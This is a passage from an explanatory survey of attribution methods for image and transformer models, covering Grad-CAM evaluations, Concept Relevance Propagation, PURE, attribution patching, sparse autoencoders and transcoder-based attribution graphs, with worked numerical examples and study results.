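Grad-CAM's low ratio is weaker evidence in its favor than it may seem. By design, the selected maps at least halve the probability on the full picture, so any heatmap that doesn't cause rerouting should lose about half its score or more. In a smaller run on VGG-16, Grad-CAM's ratio was 0.522 when the selection stopped at 75% of the original probability and 0.246 when it stopped at 25%, so the ratio depends largely on the stopping point. Integrated gradients have a lower ratio than Grad-CAM despite a very poor insertion score. The ratio can expose rerouting, but it doesn't show that a heatmap has found the right pixels. Zhang and McMillan likewise regard the ratio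 as a way to compare methods, not to certify them.

The selection step may be more useful for ranking maps than the ratio. It uses ablation to produce an ordered list of maps for each image. Because each removal takes the earlier ones into account, the step can find some of the redundant maps that single ablation misses. In the example with two interchangeable maps, the first removal is still arbitrary, but once one map is gone, the other's importance becomes visible. Comparing this list with a gradient ranking of the same maps would directly test the gradient ranking.

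### Radiologists and other users

An attribution that passes such tests can still be of little use to people. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays. One group of radiologists outlined the findings, and another group marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other methods, but all seven were significantly worse than the human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

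A heatmap that misses a small lesion may still correctly explain the model's output, just as a heatmap that highlights the tracks can correctly explain why a model labeled an image "train". But a doctor who wants to find the lesion can't rely on such a heatmap.

Heatmaps are also unreliable as a guarantee of good behavior, because developers can train a model to keep its outputs while its attributions change.

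A more direct test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the network will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) showed participants examples of a network's decisions and asked them to predict its output on new images. Some groups saw heatmaps with the examples and others did not. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method closely related to gradient × input. Participants who saw them were right about 61% of the time, compared with about 55% for the others. The heatmaps helped participants notice some of the features the network responded to, but this rarely enabled them to predict its output on a new image.

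## 2021 to 2026: from whole feature maps to finer units

A feature map's score can be accurate but misleading, as when a map that responds to both cat faces and car fronts ranks first for a taxi. From 2022 on, several groups still used the backward pass, but to examine units finer than a whole map. Others applied the same calculation to transformers, the networks behind language models and many newer image models.

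### Concept Relevance Propagation

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but merges all the maps, while a ranking separates the maps but drops their positions. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, compute a separate heatmap for each map. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer. If unit i has activation a_i and feeds unit j through the weight w_ij, it supplies z_ij = a_i · w_ij of the total z_j = Σ_i z_ij. Unit j passes its relevance R_j back in the same proportions:

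R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j, and R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}.

The relevances in each layer therefore add up to the class score. In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule is the same as gradient × activation. Suppose R_j = a_j · g_j, where g_j is the gradient at unit j. An active unit has a_j = z_j, so R_{i←j} = a_i · w_ij · g_j, and summing over j gives a_i times its own gradient. (In practice, different kinds of layers often use modified rules.)

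Concept Relevance Propagation adds a mask to this procedure:

1. Run the network on the picture and pass relevance back from one class's logit to the chosen layer.
2. Sum each map's relevance over its positions, and sort the maps by the totals.
3. Keep the relevance of one map and set the relevance of all other maps in the layer to zero.
4. Continue the backward pass to the pixels.

The resulting heatmap shows where in the input the evidence passing through this map came from, and its values add up to the map's relevance. Unlike ablation, the mask does not change the forward pass, so the heatmaps for all the maps in a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap.

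In the three-map example, gradient × activation gives relevances of 0, 2 and 1.5. Keeping only A3 sends 1.5 back to the pixels that activated its bottom right corner. Keeping only A1 gives a blank heatmap, because the mask doesn't correct for saturation.

Masking maps in several layers shows how a map depends on earlier ones. In a photograph of a bee-eater, one VGG-16 map seemed to detect animals on branches. Its relevance came largely from earlier maps for horizontal wood and colorful feathers.

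Achtibat and colleagues also illustrate a map with the photographs in which it is most relevant to a given class, rather than those that activate it most. For the map that responds to cats and cars, sorting by relevance to "cab" should put the photographs of cars first.

### Watermarks, buttons and a black border

One photograph of a safe had a watermark across the middle, and the heatmap highlighted it. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the maps by their relevance within that region and set the top 20 to zero one after another. The maps had helped the network recognize the safe, but it could still do so without them. The researchers then searched for other classes that relied on one of these maps and found more watermarked pictures, including whistles, mops and can openers. The same map also helped the network recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it to stop the network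 from relying on watermarks could damage legitimate predictions.

They also found maps that look redundant if only their activations are compared, but aren't. Four maps in another VGG-16 responded to similar buttons and keys. For "remote control", the two that detect round buttons had positive relevance and one that detects keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

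The user study used two networks, one trained to rely on a black border around the picture and one trained to ignore it. Each group of 25 people saw one type of explanation and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. People shown the new method's explanations recognized a real effect 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled one out 72.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients. The integrated gradients group was the most confident.

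The participants knew which artifact to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered it themselves. The new method gave them example photographs along with the heatmaps, and the photographs may account for part of its lead. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applies the same masking to networks that outline or locate objects.

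### PURE: splitting a unit by what activates it

Choosing better photographs still leaves a polysemantic map in one piece. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, try to split it, on the assumption that each meaning reaches the unit through different units in the layer below. They take the 100 images that activate unit k most. For each image they compute the contribution of every lower-layer unit i,

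R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i.

This is gradient × activation again, but the output is the unit's own activation instead of a class score. Each image gets a list of contributions. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the lists into groups, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. A new image goes to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

Suppose four lower maps detect whiskers, fur, wheels and windshields. Photographs of cats might give contributions near (4, 3, 0, 0) and photographs of taxis near (0, 0, 5, 2). The clusters are easy to tell apart even if the unit's activation is 7 in both cases.

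Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the last feature layer of three ResNets. PURE split one unit into parts that respond to lipstick and boars, and another into parts that respond to printed letters and orcas. To evaluate the splits, they cropped each image to the region that activated the unit and compared the crops using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Crops from the same group should be close together and crops from different groups far apart. PURE separated the groups better than clustering by the whole layer's activations, which also reflect objects unrelated to the unit. It did almost as well as clustering the crops themselves with another large vision model.

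Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is an imperfect way to judge whether images show the same feature. One unit seemed to detect triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the windmills and dogs in different groups, although the network may represent both with the same feature.

In ResNet-50, splitting helped substantially for only a few hundred of the 2,048 units, a far smaller share than in the study of clustered compositional explanations, which also counted weak activations. Splitting also requires choosing the number of groups in advance, and two groups are too few for a unit with three meanings.

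For ranking, PURE mainly improves the label. It assigns each image to one virtual unit, so the map's score for a picture of a cat on a taxi still combines the cat and the taxi.

### What carries over to transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Attention heads move information between patches, and small networks called MLPs process each patch separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total for the patch. The values of one entry in the list across all patches form a grid much like a feature map, so the hooks, the backward pass and the sum over positions work as before.

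However, a single entry in the running total is a less natural unit to rank than a feature map. In a convolutional network, ReLU acts on each map separately, which distinguishes individual maps from mixtures of them. Little distinguishes individual entries in this way. Researchers therefore usually rank either whole components, such as attention heads, or directions that they have to learn first.

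Zero is also a less natural baseline for attention heads than for convolutional filters. After a ReLU, zero can mean that a filter found nothing, but no value of an attention head's output has that meaning. Attention also multiplies activations by weights that a softmax computes from activations, and the softmax is another place where gradients can saturate.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input instead of with zero. Researchers run the model on two inputs, such as a photograph and a copy with the object blurred. They copy one component's activation from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component.

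Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all these effects with one backward pass. If a is the original activation and a′ its replacement, then

y(a′) − y(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a,

with the gradient taken at a. Setting a′ to zero gives −a · ∂y/∂a, the first-order estimate behind the Taylor criterion. Attribution patching is thus gradient × activation with a different baseline.

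It also has the same weakness. In the three-map example, suppose a second picture has s1 = 1 instead of 4 and the other maps are unchanged. Copying A1 from the second picture into the first lowers the score by 2, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at s1 = 4 is zero. Copying A1 from the first picture into the second raises the score by 2, but the estimate is 3 because s1 rises by 3 and the gradient at s1 = 1 is 1.

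*AtP* (2024) examines such errors in language models and finds two causes of missed components, one of which is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one word, a small change barely affects its attention, but a large change might redirect it. The paper corrects for this by recomputing the softmax with the replacement value and using the gradient only for later steps.

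The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another. If the gradient estimates the drop as 5, the estimated total is 0 instead of 2. Randomly switching off parts of the backward pass breaks up such cancellations, so the component gets a nonzero score in some passes.

*AtP* also proposes a check for components that the estimate still misses. The check sets aside the high-ranking components and patches random subsets of the rest. If even large subsets have little effect, the estimate is unlikely to have missed a major component. The same check could help with redundant feature maps, since a random subset will sometimes contain both maps of a pair that would be missed by removing one map at a time.

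*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates for attention heads, then uses second derivatives to correct only those estimates. This revives the idea behind Optimal Brain Damage and applies it to whole heads. The correction would not help with a logit in a network made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, where the errors come from kinks, as with A1, rather than curvature.

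### Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats

In a transformer, gradients can agree with ablation much more closely on some tasks than on others. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer sequences. Each network had four layers, with 16 attention heads and 4 MLPs in total. Ye ranked these 20 components by gradient and by ablation, measured as the drop in accuracy when a component's output was replaced with its average.

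The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Among the ten sorting networks, which differed only in their random starting point, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34. On sorting, the gradient tended to overrate second-layer heads, which Ye calls "Gradient Bloats", and to underrate last-layer heads, which Ye calls "Hidden Heroes".

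These figures reveal little about gradient × activation, because Ye's score is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to a component's weights. It ignores the activations and the gradient's sign, like the norm that Lo and colleagues used in 2015. Differences in scale between layers may also explain part of the mismatch. In the sorting networks, the average gradient was more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last. Ye corrects for the number of weights but not for these differences. Correcting for them greatly improved Molchanov and colleagues' ranking across the layers of VGG-16.

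Ye's explanation is redundancy. Removing the overrated components of the sorting networks one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls the joint drop 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares it with the average single drop rather than the sum of the single drops. At Ye's threshold, each network had about 3.5 overrated heads on average. If those were the components removed, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be roughly four times as large.

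That is still strong evidence of redundancy, but it weakens the case against the gradient. The gradient ranked these components highly, and the sorting networks needed them as a group. They looked unimportant because they were ablated one at a time. In another test on sorting, removing the top two "bloats" lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the top two "heroes", though the results varied widely between networks. On reversal, removing the bloats did less damage than removing the heroes, as the names suggest, with losses of 10.1 and 36.4 points respectively.

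### Sparse autoencoders

Neither heads nor single entries are guaranteed to have one meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features. There are usually many more features than entries in the layer, but only a few are active at a time. The hope is that each one then has a single meaning. If a is the list of activations, the result is

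a = Σ_i z_i · d_i + b + ε,

where z_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction in the layer, b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error. Training keeps both ε and the number of active features small.

Ranking these features takes no new machinery. If g is the gradient of the output at a, the chain rule gives a gradient of g·d_i for feature i. This is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, with a learned direction in place of one that the user defines with examples. Multiplying by z_i estimates the effect of removing the feature. Over the whole layer,

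g·a = Σ_i z_i · (g·d_i) + g·b + g·ε,

so the reconstruction error gets a score of its own.

In the three-map example, the activations are the three sums (4, 4, 2) and the gradient is (0, 0.5, 0.75). Suppose an autoencoder with b = 0 finds one feature of strength 5 in the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and another of strength 2 in the direction (0, 0, 1). Together they rebuild (4, 3, 2), leaving an error of (0, 1, 0). The features score 1.5 each and the error scores 0.5, so a seventh of the total belongs to no feature. The total of 3.5 is the same as for gradient × activation on the original maps, so the 3 points lost to saturation are still missing.

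### Named concepts from Saarbrücken

In November 2026 the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken announced a system that explains image models in words. The announcement, idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a malignant mole without showing what in the image led to that result. In the underlying research, *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representation of each image patch. The autoencoder has 8,192 features, of which about 12 are active per patch. Because the features are computed patch by patch, each one has a rough map of where in the image it is active.

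The training also makes the first group of features reconstruct the activations on its own, which encourages that group to represent general concepts and leaves details to later groups. CLIP matches pictures with text, so the researchers can name a feature by finding the words whose direction in CLIP is closest to the feature's.

A linear classifier on these features got 78.9% of ImageNet photographs right, compared with 80.2% for one on CLIP's ordinary output. On pictures of places, the accuracies were 55.4% and 55.1%. Because the classifier is linear, as in class activation mapping, its weights and the pooled strengths give each concept's exact contribution without a gradient.

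This makes the last step of a prediction much easier to read, but it explains the new classifier, not how CLIP arrived at the concepts. Nearly equal accuracy also doesn't mean the reconstruction error is small, because a classifier can do well without much of the information in a layer.

People judged more than half of the concepts they reviewed to be mostly or completely consistent. The links between general and specific concepts are less certain. A language model checked 1,000 linked pairs and found only 376 in which both concepts were consistent and the link had a clear direction. It agreed with the system's direction for 300 of those.

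### DifFRACT: how much the features leave unexplained

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measured the unexplained part in an image generator. Their main model, FLUX.1[schnell], turns noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a written prompt. It processes image patches and words in separate streams that exchange information through attention.

Some work uses transcoders instead of autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through rarely active features. In a direct comparison, transcoders were about as accurate as, or slightly more accurate than, autoencoders with the same number of active features. Their advantage is that they let researchers trace a feature back through an MLP to earlier features.

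The score for each link is the earlier feature's strength times the gradient of the later feature's value before its ReLU. That value is informative even when the later feature is off. Mazur and colleagues hold the attention weights and the scaling in the normalization layers fixed, which makes the model linear between the features. The scores therefore add up exactly before any small ones are dropped. Because the attention weights are fixed, the scores can't be used to explain why those weights have the values they do.

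The table shows what accounts for the later feature's value, excluding constant terms. The figures are averages over 51 features in the image stream and 35 in the text stream.

| Source | Image stream | Text stream |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Errors | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Model inputs | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Links below the size threshold | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Links removed to simplify the graph | 4.4% | 5.8% |

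The errors include both reconstruction errors and features that the researchers didn't trace further because they lacked computing time. In a related model, FLUX.1[dev], the transcoders' reconstruction errors alone accounted for 4% to 23% of the variance in the image stream's MLP outputs, depending on the layer. A ranking of image features in such a model therefore omits a large part of the computation, whereas a ranking of a convolutional layer's own maps includes everything in the layer.

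Mazur and colleagues also compared their graphs with ablation in the original model. For each of the 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, used a forward hook to remove each one at a single position, and measured how the other 29 changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual change averaged 0.68 for the image stream and 0.55 for the text stream, with individual graphs ranging from 0.32 to 0.90.

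This is respectable agreement for a linear model with fixed attention. But the graphs came from the paper's own case studies, and the test covered only features that the graphs ranked highly, so it provides little evidence about important features they missed. It also compared the size of each effect but not its sign.

A further experiment evaluated the generated pictures. The generator tends to make some objects red even when the prompt asks for another color, such as a white stop sign. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three other features, which they chose by different methods. An annotator who didn't know which method had been used judged 240 pictures for each.

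| Choice of companions | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in color between the last two rows isn't statistically significant, so the graph's main advantage over co-activation was that it ruined fewer objects. The intervention multiplied each feature's strength by −80 instead of setting it to zero. The experiment therefore shows that the graph can find features useful for changing a picture, but it doesn't measure how much those features contributed to the original.
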